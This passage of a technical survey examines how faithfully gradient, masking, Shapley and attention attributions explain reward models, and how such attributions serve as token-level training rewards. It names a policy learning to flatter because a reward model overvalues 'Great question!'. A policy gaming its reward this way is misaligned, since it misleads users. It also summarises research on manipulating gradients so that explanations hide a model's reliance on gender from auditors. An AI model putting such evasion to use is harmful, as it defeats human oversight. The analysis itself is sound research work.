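LIME masks random sets of words and fits a linear model to the resulting scores. On BERT, the crudest method scored highest by a wide margin, and IG with a padding baseline came last. On the LSTM, gradient length came last, and the other five methods all averaged between 0.82 and 0.88. Increasing the number of integration steps from 100 to 1,000 usually changed precision by no more than 3%, so the completeness error probably wasn't the problem.

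On BERT, IG with a zero baseline matched gradient times input in all nine cases, possibly because BERT rescales each token's vector right after the embedding step, so shrinking the vector towards zero hardly affects the output until the end of the path. Many newer transformers, including those in the Llama family, also pass an unscaled copy of the vector to later layers, so the two methods may not match in a reward model built on one. The poor result for padding is more worrying because padding is a common baseline for reward models.

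Reward models avoid one problem with attributing class probabilities, because a reward is already a raw score. With the mask baseline and 1,000 steps, IG's average on BERT fell from 0.65 to 0.46 when Bastings and colleagues attributed the class probability instead of the logit, the raw score that the network converts into a probability. The problem returns if someone attributes the Bradley-Terry probability of a preference, which flattens out once one response scores far above the other, so it is better to attribute the difference in scores.

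The success of gradient length is less useful for reward models. A length is never negative, so it can locate a phrase that matters but doesn't show whether the model rewards or penalises it. The lengths also don't sum to a meaningful total or predict how many points the reward would change. Precision is a fairly lenient test because it checks only which tokens rank highest, not the sign or size of their attributions.

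Bastings and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment has other limits, since they trained each model only once and used only English text, two classes and two architectures. Its great advantage is that the models were trained on texts containing the cues, so the test doesn't depend on how they react to damaged text. The protocol would also work well for a reward model. A researcher could insert a rare phrase into the chosen response in a fifth of the preference pairs, train the model on the pairs, and check whether the phrase gets the largest positive attribution.

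### Manipulating the gradients

In tests with planted cues, the model's developer wants the attribution method to work. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) considered a developer who wants to mislead an auditor. They altered BERT-based classifiers so that the gradients pointed to irrelevant words while the predictions barely changed; for sentiment, 99% stayed the same. In one version, they made the gradients point to the first word of the text and counted how often an attribution method ranked that word highest.

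| Task | Gradient times input (absolute value) | IG |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 8.3% → 99.5% | 2.2% → 2.8% |
| Inference between two sentences | 0.6% → 98.3% | 0.3% → 2.5% |
| Question answering | 0.5% → 49.0% | 5.6% → 5.6% |
| Surgeon or physician, from a biography | 5.8% → 97.4% | 1.0% → 2.9% |

In the last task, Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to rely on gender, then hid this reliance from the gradient-based maps.

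IG was largely robust to these manipulations. Implementation invariance helps to explain why, since the altered models computed nearly the same function as the originals. A small ripple such as 0.01 sin(1000x) can have a gradient of 10, but it changes the output by at most 0.02 over any interval. It can therefore distort the gradient at a single point much more than IG's integral, which averages out nearly all of the ripple's slope. This protection is only partial, because completeness constrains only the sum of the attributions, and large attributions on different tokens can cancel. When Wang and colleagues also retrained the original sentiment model to have small gradients, IG ranked the first word top in 47.8% of cases.

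On a reward model, the risk is worse for prompt tokens and probably similar for response tokens. A developer could use the arbitrary offset to give the prompt tokens almost any attributions without changing any preferences. IG doesn't prevent this, because the offset changes the score between baseline and input. Attributing the difference in score between two responses does prevent it.

### Embeddings that match no word

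IG's straight-line path from the baseline to the input passes through points that are not the embeddings of any token. Sanyal and Ren (2021) argued in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* that gradients at such points can distort the attributions, because the model was trained only on the embeddings of real words. They replaced the straight line with a path that passes close to real words. At each step, the method picks a nearby word as an anchor, then adjusts the anchor's embedding so that every entry moves from its baseline value toward its actual value without reversing.

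*Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) argues that these intermediate points can still lie far from both the original word and the baseline word. It proposes another way to choose them and uses a mask token as the baseline.

Both papers deal with one word at a time, but a model's input is a whole sequence. Even if every point on the path were the exact embedding of a real word, a response made of 300 such words would be gibberish. The new paths also can't fix IG's failures on the two toy rewards from the worked example.

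This problem also affects scalar rewards and may be worse for them. Unlike a class probability, a reward score isn't confined to the range from 0 to 1, so a strange input halfway along the path might score −6 when the baseline scores −1.0 and the response 2.5. The fall of 5 and the rise of 8.5 still add up to 3.5, the difference between the endpoints. But if some tokens cause most of the fall and others most of the rise, both groups get large attributions that have little to do with either endpoint. Plotting the score along the path would show such a dip, and it needs no extra forward passes because IG already runs one at each of those points.

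### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim, 2024) identifies a limit that no choice of baseline or path removes. If the class of possible models is rich enough, complete and linear attribution methods, including IG and Shapley values, can be no better than random guessing for inferring how a model behaves near the input.

One input variable is enough to see the idea. Let x be 1, with a baseline of 0, and compare two rewards:

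r₁ = x and r₂ = 3x − 2x²

Both r₁ and r₂ are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness requires an attribution of 1 for each. But at x = 1 the slope of r₁ is 1 and the slope of r₂ is 3 − 4 = −1, so increasing x slightly raises r₁ and lowers r₂. Any rule that uses only the attribution gives the same answer for both, so if it correctly flags every reward like r₂, it also wrongly flags every reward like r₁. With IG, the same problem arises for each token in any reward that is a sum of separate functions of its tokens.

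The argument needs three assumptions:

- The method is complete and linear. The plain gradient isn't complete, and it tells r₁ from r₂ immediately.
- The models can bend freely between the baseline and the neighbourhood of the input. Neural networks can, but linear models can't, and for them IG gives the right slope as long as the input differs from the baseline.
- The user wants to know about behaviour near the input and has nothing but the attribution to go on. Running the model on a few edited inputs escapes the theorem altogether.

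The theorem shows that the attributions alone can't rule out that IG misleads on a particular trained network, but not that it does. It also doesn't affect comparisons with the baseline itself, which completeness covers.

Sarpong and Commey conclude from the result that choosing a method means choosing which axioms to keep. That is fair as advice, but IG's axioms are consistent with one another, since IG satisfies them all. The problem is that satisfying them doesn't answer the question people usually ask.

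The theorem is about a single output number, so it applies to reward models, which output a scalar. In text, the closest equivalent of a small input change is replacing a word with a similar one. If "great" has an attribution of 0.8 against a padding baseline, that does not reliably indicate how the reward would change if the writer had used "good" instead.

### Three measures of faithfulness, and why they disagree

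Attribution methods often give different explanations of the same output. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of one prediction was below 0.5. Faithfulness scores conflict too, which makes it hard to choose a method by its score.

Three measures of faithfulness are common. For a fixed prompt, r(y) is the score of response y, and R is the set of tokens that an explanation picks out, usually the few with the highest attributions.

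Comprehensiveness = r(y) − r(y without R)

Sufficiency = r(y) − r(R alone)

Infidelity = E[(Σₜ aₜIₜ − (r(y) − r(y − I)))²]

High comprehensiveness is good because it means that removing the chosen tokens lowers the score. Sufficiency, despite its name, is better when low, since the chosen tokens alone then maintain the score. In the formula for infidelity, aₜ is the attribution of token t, I is a random change to the input and E is the average over such changes. If each change removes one token, Iₜ is 1 for that token and 0 for the rest. Infidelity is then the average squared difference between a token's attribution and the score drop from removing that token. On both toy rewards, IG has an infidelity of 0.25 because each token's attribution is off by 0.5.

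Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, constructed an example in which each measure ranks a different explanation highest. An input with four features scores 20. Removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The three candidate explanations are lists of attributions, and R is always the top two features.

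| Attributions | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The first list exactly predicts the effect of removing any one feature, but it comes last on the other two measures. Its top two features score only 1 point without the others because the model rewards combinations. Removing those top two leaves 6 points, while removing the last two leaves 1.

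Shanklin and colleagues accept that the measures disagree and don't look for a single correct one. They use "faithful" to mean only that an explanation makes an accurate claim about the model, and a list of numbers doesn't specify a claim. The numbers could mean that the score depends on the top tokens, that those tokens are enough to produce the score, or that each number predicts the effect of an edit. Whoever uses the explanation has to choose one of these claims and justify the choice by what the explanation is for.

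The main example is the notice of reasons that American lenders must send to people they turn down. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, though neither raises it alone, while late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 each to the short history and the heavy use, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. But correcting either the short history or the heavy use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed problems.

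For reward models, the choice of faithfulness metric also depends on how the attributions will be used. A developer looking for a phrase that inflates scores can use comprehensiveness, which measures how much the score drops when the phrase is removed. Sufficiency tests whether a phrase, such as a piece of flattery, is enough on its own for a high score. Low infidelity matters most if the attribution values will be used directly, for example as rewards for individual tokens.

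All three measures use differences between scores for the same prompt, so the reward's arbitrary offset cancels, but its scale does not. Multiplying every reward and every attribution by 10 multiplies comprehensiveness by 10 and infidelity by 100 without changing any preference, so neither measure is comparable between reward models unless someone standardises the scores first. The usual measures also assume that a higher score supports the output being explained, as it does for a classifier's chosen class. Shanklin and colleagues note that other numerical outputs need a separate decision about which changes count in an explanation's favour. When a response has a suspiciously low score, the tokens of interest are those with the most negative attributions, and the formulas need their signs reversed.

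All these tests also have the validity problem described earlier, because they run the model on unnatural inputs. Sufficiency is affected most, since a response cut down to five scattered words may score badly simply because it is incoherent. Deletion also shortens the response, so on a reward model that favours length, comprehensiveness reflects both which words were removed and how much shorter the response became. Replacing the words with padding keeps the length the same, but the padded response is also unfamiliar input.

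One answer is to retrain the model on texts with the tokens removed, but the test then measures a different model. Madsen and colleagues instead mask anywhere from none to all of the tokens during the original training, so that masked test inputs resemble the language model's training data. Developers could train a reward model on masked responses in a similar way. Deletion tests on it would then be much easier to interpret, and IG would have a meaningful baseline. But the masking has to happen during training, so this approach can't help explain a reward model that already exists.

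## Gradient attributions used as token-level training rewards

Developers can also use attributions to train a policy. The usual algorithms give every token of a response the same credit, so when a correct answer includes a pointless detour, training reinforces the detour as much as the solution. Several recent methods use a reward model's gradients to decide which tokens get more credit. Researchers judge these methods by the trained policy's benchmark scores, which are much easier to measure than faithfulness but may be weak evidence of it.

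Most of this work builds on GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). The policy writes a group of responses to one prompt, and the advantage of response n compares its reward with the others:

Âₙ = (Rₙ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If four of eight answers to a maths problem are correct (reward 1) and four are wrong (reward −1), the mean reward is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. Every token of a correct answer then has an advantage of 1, and every token of a wrong answer has an advantage of −1. Training makes tokens with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

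### Process-to-Token attribution

A process reward model gives each reasoning step its own score Rₛ, but a step can contain hundreds of tokens. The method of Wu and colleagues, Process-to-Token attribution (P2T), divides the step's score among them. The influence of token i is the drop in the score when a "null token", normally padding, takes its place:

Iᵢ = R(E) − R(E with e₀ in place of eᵢ)

where e₀ is the embedding of the null token. Measuring this exactly takes one forward pass per token, so P2T estimates it from the gradient at the actual text:

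Iᵢ ≈ ∇ᵢR(E) · (eᵢ − e₀)

This is the same as integrated gradients (IG) with a single step and e₀ as the baseline at every position. P2T then turns the influences into weights and the weights into rewards:

wᵢ = |Iᵢ| / Σⱼ |Iⱼ|

Rᵢ = Rₛ + η wᵢ Rₛ

The sum runs over the tokens of the step, and η is 0.5 by default. Each token's final advantage is Âₙ + αRᵢ, with α = 1.

In the main experiment, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model for mathematics, and averaged its accuracy over seven benchmarks. Accuracy was 27.3% before reinforcement learning and 48.0% after GRPO with a reward for correct final answers. Adding the step scores raised it to 50.6%, and adding the token weights as well raised it to 53.8%. P2T also beat plain GRPO in all 40 combinations of model and benchmark they tried, but only the Qwen2.5-Math-7B experiment separates the effect of the token weights from that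 of the step scores.

The gain of 3.2 points from the weights is surprisingly large. The weights in a step add up to 1, so in a step of 100 tokens the average weight is 0.01, and P2T raises the average token's reward by 0.5%. A token needs a weight of 0.2 to get a 10% larger reward. So either a few tokens have most of the weight, or tiny changes in reward matter a lot, or some of the gain is luck. Wu and colleagues don't report how concentrated the weights are or how much the scores vary between repeated runs.

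The choice of process reward model mattered about as much as the attribution. When two other models replaced ReasonFlux-PRM-7B, P2T scored 52.4% and 50.0%. The second score is lower than ReasonFlux's score without token weights. Wu and colleagues don't report results for the other two models' step scores alone, so it isn't clear that the token weights helped with either model.

### Changing the null token

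Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with four null tokens.

| Null token | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Padding token | 53.8% |
| Mean embedding of the vocabulary | 52.5% |
| Zero vector | 51.4% |
| End-of-turn token | 50.3% |
| No token weights (step scores only) | 50.6% |

They explain the differences by how neutral each baseline is. The end-of-turn token marks a finished response, which bears on what the process reward model judges, so inserting it adds a signal instead of removing one. The zero vector and the mean embedding are artificial inputs the model never received in training. Padding has neither problem.

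This explanation fits the exact definition of influence better than the estimate, because P2T never runs the reward model on a null token. The estimate is ∇ᵢR · eᵢ − ∇ᵢR · e₀, and the gradient is the same in all four cases, so changing the null token changes only the second term. The end-of-turn token may do badly because the score is very sensitive to changes in the direction of that token's embedding, which would make the second term much larger than the first.

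The comparison therefore supports subtracting the padding embedding from each word. It provides little evidence about IG, which starts from a whole response of padding and did worst with that baseline in the BERT tests of Bastings and colleagues. The gaps between neighbouring rows are only 1.1 to 1.3 points, which could be noise if each row comes from a single run.

The weights based on the end-of-turn token, at the bottom of the table, are uneven across tokens, as the padding weights are, but they did no better than using no token weights. So uneven weights don't seem to help automatically.

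### Why the signs were dropped

Wu and colleagues also tried a version of P2T that keeps the sign of each influence:

Rᵢ = Rₛ + η sign(Iᵢ) wᵢ |Rₛ|

It scored 52.6%, against 53.8% for the absolute values. An invented step of three tokens shows how the two rules differ.

| Influence | Absolute, good step (Rₛ = 1) | Signed, good step | Absolute, bad step (Rₛ = −1) | Signed, bad step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
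| 0.6 | 1.30 | 1.30 | −1.30 | −0.70 |
| −0.3 | 1.15 | 0.85 | −1.15 | −1.15 |
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 1.05 | −1.05 | −0.95 |

In the bad step, the absolute rule gives the heaviest penalty to the token that did most to raise the score. Wu and colleagues call the most heavily penalised tokens the culprits, but absolute values don't show whether a token made the step better or worse. The signed rule gives the token that most raised the score the lightest penalty, which seems more sensible.

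They suggest that the result was worse because positive and negative terms usually don't balance within a step. With the absolute rule, the extra rewards always add up to ηRₛ, here 0.5 or −0.5. With the signed rule, they add up to 0.2 in both steps, and in general the sum could be anything between −0.5 and 0.5. The signed rule therefore changes the step's total reward as well as how that reward is divided among the tokens. A fairer test would subtract the average extra reward from every token, so that only the division changed. Wu and colleagues leave better uses of the sign to future work.

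Another problem with this comparison is that two versions of the paper label the numbers differently. The account above follows the revised version. In the version that Wu and colleagues published in June 2026 at CVPR, a computer vision conference, 52.6% is for the one-step gradient and 53.8% is for integrated gradients. That version also computes the weights with a softmax over signed influences and sets α to 0.1 instead of 1 for the Qwen2.5 models. The headline results are identical in both versions, though the two recipes would produce different rewards.

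If the CVPR labels are right, the experiment is a rare comparison of IG with a plain gradient as a training reward, in which IG scored 1.2 points higher, and it provides no evidence about signs. The CVPR version also varies a setting m, presumably the number of integration steps, and accuracy falls from 53.8% to 53.0% as m rises from 3 to 5. If so, more accurate integration made training slightly worse. Neither reading deserves much weight until someone repeats the experiment.

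### Grad2Reward

*Grad2Reward* applies a similar idea to tasks without a checkable answer, such as medical advice. The score comes from a language model judge, which is a frozen copy of the policy from before training. The judge reads the prompt, the response and one criterion from a list, then answers true or false. The response earns w points if it meets the criterion.

The method takes the gradient of the log-probability of the judge's verdict z and multiplies it by each token's embedding:

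bₜ = eₜ · ∇ₜ log p(z)

This is gradient times input, or equivalently P2T's estimate with a zero vector as the null token. A softmax turns the results into shares of the reward r:

sₜ = exp(bₜ/τ) / Σₖ exp(bₖ/τ)

rₜ = sₜ r

The temperature τ controls how unequal the shares are. With τ = 1, attributions of 2, 0 and −2 become shares of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, so the last token gets a small positive reward even though it counted against the judge's verdict. The softmax keeps the order of the attributions but discards their signs, because adding the same number to every attribution leaves the shares unchanged. Attributions of 5, 3 and 1, which all support the verdict, give the same three shares, as do −1, −3 and −5. P2T's absolute values would turn the attributions of 2, 0 and −2 into shares of 0.5, 0 and 0.5.

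For a training reward, the softmax has an advantage over absolute values because it gives the largest shares to the tokens that did most to produce the judge's verdict. When a response meets a criterion that describes a fault and carries negative points, those tokens get most of the penalty. But the shares also depend on how confident the judge is. For a choice between true and false, the gradient of log p is (1 − p) times the gradient of the difference between the two logits. At p = 0.99, the attributions are therefore a hundredth of those for the logit difference, and the shares are nearly equal unless τ is very small.

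*Grad2Reward* reports results for three policies on four datasets, scored by two separate grader models. One of its two baselines is GRPO with a single reward per response. The other, RuscaRL, also gives one reward per response but uses the criteria to guide what the policy tries during training. These are the scores for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with the first grader:

| Training | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | ResearchQA | RaR-Science |
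|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 27.7 | 41.2 | 36.2 |
| GRPO | 39.5 | 32.7 | 53.1 | 41.6 |
| RuscaRL | 40.7 | 34.3 | 53.9 | 44.1 |
| Grad2Reward | 44.5 | 35.5 | 55.0 | 43.5 |
| Length of gradient (L1 norm) | 38.7 | 33.1 | 55.6 | 37.8 |
| Length of gradient (L2 norm) | 38.0 | 34.5 | 54.9 | 40.0 |

Grad2Reward beat GRPO in all 24 combinations of policy, dataset and grader, by 0.4 to 5.4 points. It beat RuscaRL in 20 of the 24.

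The last two rows come from an ablation that replaced gradient times embedding with the length of the gradient vector. The paper concludes that all the gradient-based rewards improve on GRPO, but the row labelled GRPO in its ablation table repeats the untrained model's scores. Compared with the real GRPO scores, each length-based version scores higher on two datasets and lower on two. So dense rewards didn't reliably help on their own, and gradient times embedding must have contributed something that gradient length did not. The two may also differ in how unequal the softmax makes the shares.

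The method also differs from GRPO in basing each token's advantage on its return, the sum of the rewards from that token to the end of the response. This can affect training even without attribution. Suppose a response of four tokens earns 1 point and every token gets an equal share. The returns are 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, with an average of 0.625. Even if every response in the group earns the same reward, training reinforces the first two tokens and suppresses the last two, while GRPO would give every token an advantage of zero. The paper doesn't include a run with equal shares, which would have measured this effect. The length-based versions compute returns the same way but don't reliably beat GRPO, so position alone probably doesn't explain the gain.

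The method also works on a scalar reward model, using the gradient of the score instead of the gradient of the verdict. Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained this way matched or beat three methods based on process reward models on five of six mathematics benchmarks. The comparison did not include a run with the same reward model but no token rewards, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from the attribution.

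### Shuffling the weights

The simplest way to test whether it matters which tokens get the credit is to shuffle a method's weights randomly across token positions. Neither Wu and colleagues nor *Grad2Reward* tried this or any other random weighting. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on its own method, DATC, which uses ordinary preference reward models.

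DATC also starts from the gradient of the score with respect to each embedding, but it compares the token the policy wrote with the other tokens the policy might have written there. If the policy was choosing between two tokens and gave the one it wrote a probability of p, the credit works out as

d = 2p(1 − p)² Δ/σ

where Δ is the gradient's estimate of how far the score would fall if the other token took its place, and σ is the scale of rewards in the group. The weights are a softmax of the credits multiplied by the response's advantage, rescaled to average 1. In a good response, the tokens that raised the score get the most reinforcement. In a bad one, the tokens that lowered it get the most suppression, so DATC uses the signs that P2T discards.

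Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base with several methods under identical settings. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure how often the policy's responses win against reference responses.

| Method | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | Mean reward score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.39% | 28.49% | 10.87 |
| P2T | 36.40% | 29.68% | 10.96 |
| DATC | 49.57% | 39.31% | 13.35 |
| DATC with shuffled weights | 32.62% | 26.99% | 10.73 |
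| DATC with magnitudes only | 1.53% | 1.23% | −4.02 |

Shuffling removed the whole gain and left the policy slightly worse than GRPO. The drop of 17 points on AlpacaEval is far larger than the standard deviation of 1.12 across three runs of DATC. This is good evidence that the reward model's gradients contain information about which tokens to train on. Using the lengths of the vectors without their directions lowered scores to well below their level before reinforcement learning.

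P2T performed about as well as GRPO here. Hu and colleagues were testing P2T as a competitor to their own method, and they applied it to whole responses scored by a preference model, while Wu and colleagues designed it for reasoning steps. Still, this setting is the closest to an ordinary reward model, and P2T's advantage in mathematics didn't carry over to it.

### From better training to faithfulness

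P2T defines a token's influence as the effect of replacing it, but estimates that effect using only the gradient at the actual text, so the estimate could be far off. Its faithfulness would be easy to test by replacing tokens one at a time and comparing the changes in score with the estimates. Wu and colleagues call their token rewards high-fidelity but report no such comparison, and *Grad2Reward* doesn't report one either.

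Better training results can't replace that comparison, partly because neither method trains on the attributions themselves. P2T divides by the total influence in the step, so influences of 0.6, −0.3 and 0.1 produce the same weights as influences a hundred times smaller. A policy could benefit from these weights even if every estimate had the wrong size and half had the wrong sign.

The best credit for training can also differ from a faithful attribution. If the policy gave a token a probability of 0.99, there was hardly any decision to reinforce. DATC's credit for that token is about 0.0002 Δ/σ, compared with 0.25 Δ/σ at a probability of 0.5, even if replacing the token would sharply lower the score. This would be badly wrong as an explanation of the reward model, but it makes sense as a training signal. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) goes further and gives smaller weights to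 tokens with higher counterfactual sensitivity, the opposite of P2T's rule.

A faithful attribution can even make training worse. If a reward model overvalues the phrase "Great question!", a faithful attribution concentrates the reward on that phrase, and the policy learns to flatter sooner. Spreading the reward over the rest of the answer would be less faithful but might well produce a better policy.

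Studies also rank the methods differently. Gradient length easily beat gradient times input at finding the cues that Bastings and colleagues planted for BERT. In *Grad2Reward*, rewards from gradient times embedding produced the better policy on three of four datasets. These results don't contradict each other, because the models and tasks differ, but they are a reason not to infer one ranking from the other.

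Checking the estimates directly would be feasible. Exact replacement of every token in 400 responses of 300 tokens takes about 120,000 forward passes. P2T's text-only training runs use at least 500 updates with a batch size of 256, which requires scoring at least 128,000 responses. Training a small policy on the exact influences would then show whether more accurate attributions make better rewards.

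## Masking, Shapley values and attention weights as alternatives to gradients

Masking a token and running the reward model again measures an effect that a gradient can only estimate. But the result depends on which other tokens are also masked. With the redundant reward, for example, masking one compliment has no effect unless the other is masked too. The Shapley value, a formula from the 1950s for dividing a group's winnings among its members, averages a token's effect over every combination of other masked tokens.

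### The Shapley value of a token

Let v(S) be the score when only the tokens in the set S are visible. For a response of N tokens, the Shapley value of token i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of tokens in S. Imagine uncovering the tokens one at a time in random order. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the tokens in S are visible just before token i appears, and the second is the change in score when it does. So φᵢ is the average change.

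In *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with the response "I like apples" and invented scores for all eight sets.

| Visible tokens | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| I | 0.3 |
| like | 0.5 |
| apples | 1.2 |
| I, like | 0.9 |
| I, apples | 1.3 |
| like, apples | 1.7 |
| I, like, apples | 2.1 |

For "I", the formula gives

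φ = ⅓(0.3 − 0) + ⅙(0.9 − 0.5) + ⅙(1.3 − 1.2) + ⅓(2.1 − 1.7) ≈ 0.32

The same calculation gives 0.62 for "like" and 1.17 for "apples". Before rounding, the three values add up to 2.1, because Shapley values satisfy completeness, as integrated gradients (IG) does. Because they also satisfy symmetry, using them to predict single removals on the two toy rewards gives the same errors as IG. The errors are smaller in this example, where removing "I", "like" or "apples" from the full response lowers the score by 0.4, 0.8 or 1.2, respectively.

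### Estimating the values from masked texts

A response of 300 tokens has about 10⁹⁰ subsets, so nobody can score them all. SHAP, like LIME, scores a sample of masked texts and fits a linear model to the results:

g(z) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢzᵢ

where zᵢ is 1 if token i is visible and 0 if not. The fitted φᵢ are the attributions.

SHAP weights the masked texts so that, with all of them included, the fit returns the Shapley values. It also makes the fitted model match the scores of the empty and full texts exactly. In the example, the six partial texts count equally and the attributions must add up to 2.1. "I" scores 0.3 alone, and removing it from the full response lowers the score by 0.4, so the best compromise is 0.35. The compromises for "like" and "apples" are 0.65 and 1.2. The three add up to 2.2, which is 0.1 too much, and subtracting a third of the excess from each gives 0.32, 0.62 and 1.17 again.

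LIME usually gives more weight to texts that resemble the original, and it doesn't force the total to match. If all eight texts count equally, the fit gives 0.30, 0.60 and 1.15, which add up to 2.05. Both methods also give slightly different answers each time when they use only a sample of the texts.

Owen values are another shortcut that groups the tokens, for example by grammar, and averages only over orders in which the members of a group appear together. With nested groups, the number of model calls falls from 2ᴺ to roughly N². Koo and colleagues write that Owen values provably equal Shapley values, but their own example contradicts this. With "I" and "like" in one group, the Owen values are 0.30, 0.60 and 1.20. The difference from the Shapley values is small here, but it could be larger when tokens in separate groups interact strongly.

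### Attention weights

Attention weights require far less extra computation, because the reward model computes them anyway. In each attention layer, the last token receives a weighted average of vectors from all positions, with positive weights that add up to 1. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) takes these weights from the last layer, averages them over its attention heads (parallel copies of the mechanism), and rescales them to add up to 1 over the response. A token with weight αᵢ then gets a reward of αᵢr.

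Researchers disagree about whether attention weights explain a decision. Koo and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Jain and Wallace, *Attention is not Explanation*, for the view that a token's weight may not track its effect on the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter answered the same year with *Attention is not not Explanation*. The answer depends largely on what an explanation is supposed to do. The weights show which positions the last layer reads from, but there are good reasons to doubt that they predict changes in the score, as a faithful explanation must.

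An attention weight measures how much of a vector enters the average, but not how that vector affects the score. A vector with weight 0.9 that is almost at right angles to the reward direction may affect the score less than one with weight 0.1 that points along it. By the last layer, each vector also contains information from earlier words, so a high weight on a full stop may reflect the sentence before it. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that, because the weights are never negative, good and bad parts of a response get credit of the same sign.

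### Training with these attributions

*SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses Shapley values as training rewards. It divides the reward among single tokens in very short responses, phrases from a grammatical parser in medium ones, and whole sentences in long ones. To score a subset of these units, it keeps them in their original places and replaces the rest with blank spaces. It approximates the Shapley values with Owen values and assigns each unit's value to the unit's last token.

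In one film review with a total reward of 10, SCAR gives "moving" 4.0 points and "powerful" 2.2, and gives negative values to words in "disturbing to sit through". Attention credit puts much of the reward on the final full stop. The SCAR values look much more plausible, but that doesn't show they are faithful to the reward model.

Both studies compare their methods with leaving the whole reward on the last token and with spreading it equally over all tokens. Chan and colleagues report the average reward during training, while Cao and colleagues report the reward on test prompts after training.

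| Study and task | Last token only | Equal shares | Attention | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan: film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 | – |
| Chan: summaries | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 | – |
| Chan: dialogue | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 | – |
| Cao: film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 8.48 | 9.27 |
| Cao: summaries | 1.60 | 1.68 | 2.85 | 4.35 |
| Cao: dialogue | 6.93 | 6.17 | 6.59 | 7.31 |

Giving every token an equal share of the reward uses no information about which tokens matter, so it is the right comparison for attention credit. In Chan and colleagues' dialogue task, equal shares account for 0.66 of the 0.77 points gained by attention credit. On summaries, the differences are within the margins of error. An AI judge preferred the attention-trained dialogue model to the ordinary one 69% of the time, but most of that advantage could come from spreading the reward across tokens.

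SCAR scores highest on all three tasks. AI judges preferred its summaries to those of the attention-trained model 60.3% of the time, and its dialogue responses 54.9% of the time. The baselines are less stable. Equal shares hurt on film reviews and helped on dialogue in one study, but had the opposite effects in the other, even though Cao and colleagues used Chan and colleagues' code for both tasks. The studies measured reward differently, which may explain some of this discrepancy. On film reviews, attention credit varied by 1.60 points across five runs, twice its gap to SCAR.

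Koo and colleagues search for the best mixture of the methods instead of choosing one. They use a softmax to turn the SHAP or LIME values into shares of the reward, as *Grad2Reward* does with gradients, and mix the result with the original reward. They choose the mixing weights by Bayesian optimisation. In each trial, they train the policy on 80 responses and measure its average reward on validation prompts, then use a statistical model of the results so far to pick the next weights. After 25 trials, they use the best weights for a full training run.

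In the results below, the win rate is against the model before reinforcement learning, on two datasets.

| Token rewards | HH-RLHF: score (win rate) | UltraFeedback: score (win rate) |
|---|---|---|
| None (last token only) | 5.94 (48.7%) | 4.35 (57.6%) |
| Attention | 6.24 (51.4%) | 4.42 (61.4%) |
| SHAP | 5.91 (54.0%) | 4.46 (53.8%) |
| LIME | 5.86 (54.4%) | 4.46 (59.2%) |
| SHAP and LIME, searched weights | 6.58 (56.3%) | 4.51 (64.8%) |
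| SHAP, LIME and attention, searched weights | 5.74 (51.0%) | 4.44 (59.6%) |

SHAP alone raised the win rate on one dataset and lowered it on the other. The mixture of SHAP and LIME did better than either, but adding attention made every result worse. A good search would have avoided this by giving attention a weight of zero, and Koo and colleagues accept that their search was probably too short.

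The softmax causes a further problem when the reward is negative. For "I like apples" it gives shares of 0.21, 0.29 and 0.50. Subtracting 4.2 from every score for this prompt leaves the SHAP values and all preferences unchanged, but the total becomes −2.1 and the token rewards become −0.45, −0.60 and −1.05. The most valuable word now gets the largest penalty because of an arbitrary offset. Attention shares have the same problem.

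### Policy invariance

All three papers prove that their token rewards leave the optimal policy unchanged, a property called policy invariance. The proof in *SCAR* uses the fact that the Shapley values of a response add up to its reward, so every response earns the same total as before. Every policy therefore has the same expected total reward as before, and the optimal policy does not change.

This argument depends only on the total of the Shapley values. A developer could assign the whole reward to the first token, or divide it at random, and the theorem would still hold. Koo and colleagues' softmax shares add up to 1 for any inputs. Policy invariance is a useful safety property for training, but it is no evidence that the division is right. It also applies only to the optimum, which training may never reach, so a bad division can still lead to a worse policy.

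Making SCAR's values sum exactly to the total score also distorts them slightly. The paper defines the score of an empty response as 0, but a real reward model will give a blank response some other score c. Replacing c with 0 adds c/N to the value of each of the N units, because each unit comes first in 1/N of the orderings. If c is −3 and there are ten units, a unit that never affects the score gets −0.3 instead of 0. The reward model's arbitrary offset affects the values in the same way.

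### Scores of incomplete responses

Masking methods have the validity problem described earlier, since most of the texts they score are badly damaged. A Shapley value averages a token's effect on the score over random orders of adding tokens. The token is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order, so about half of its Shapley value comes from texts with more than half of the response missing.

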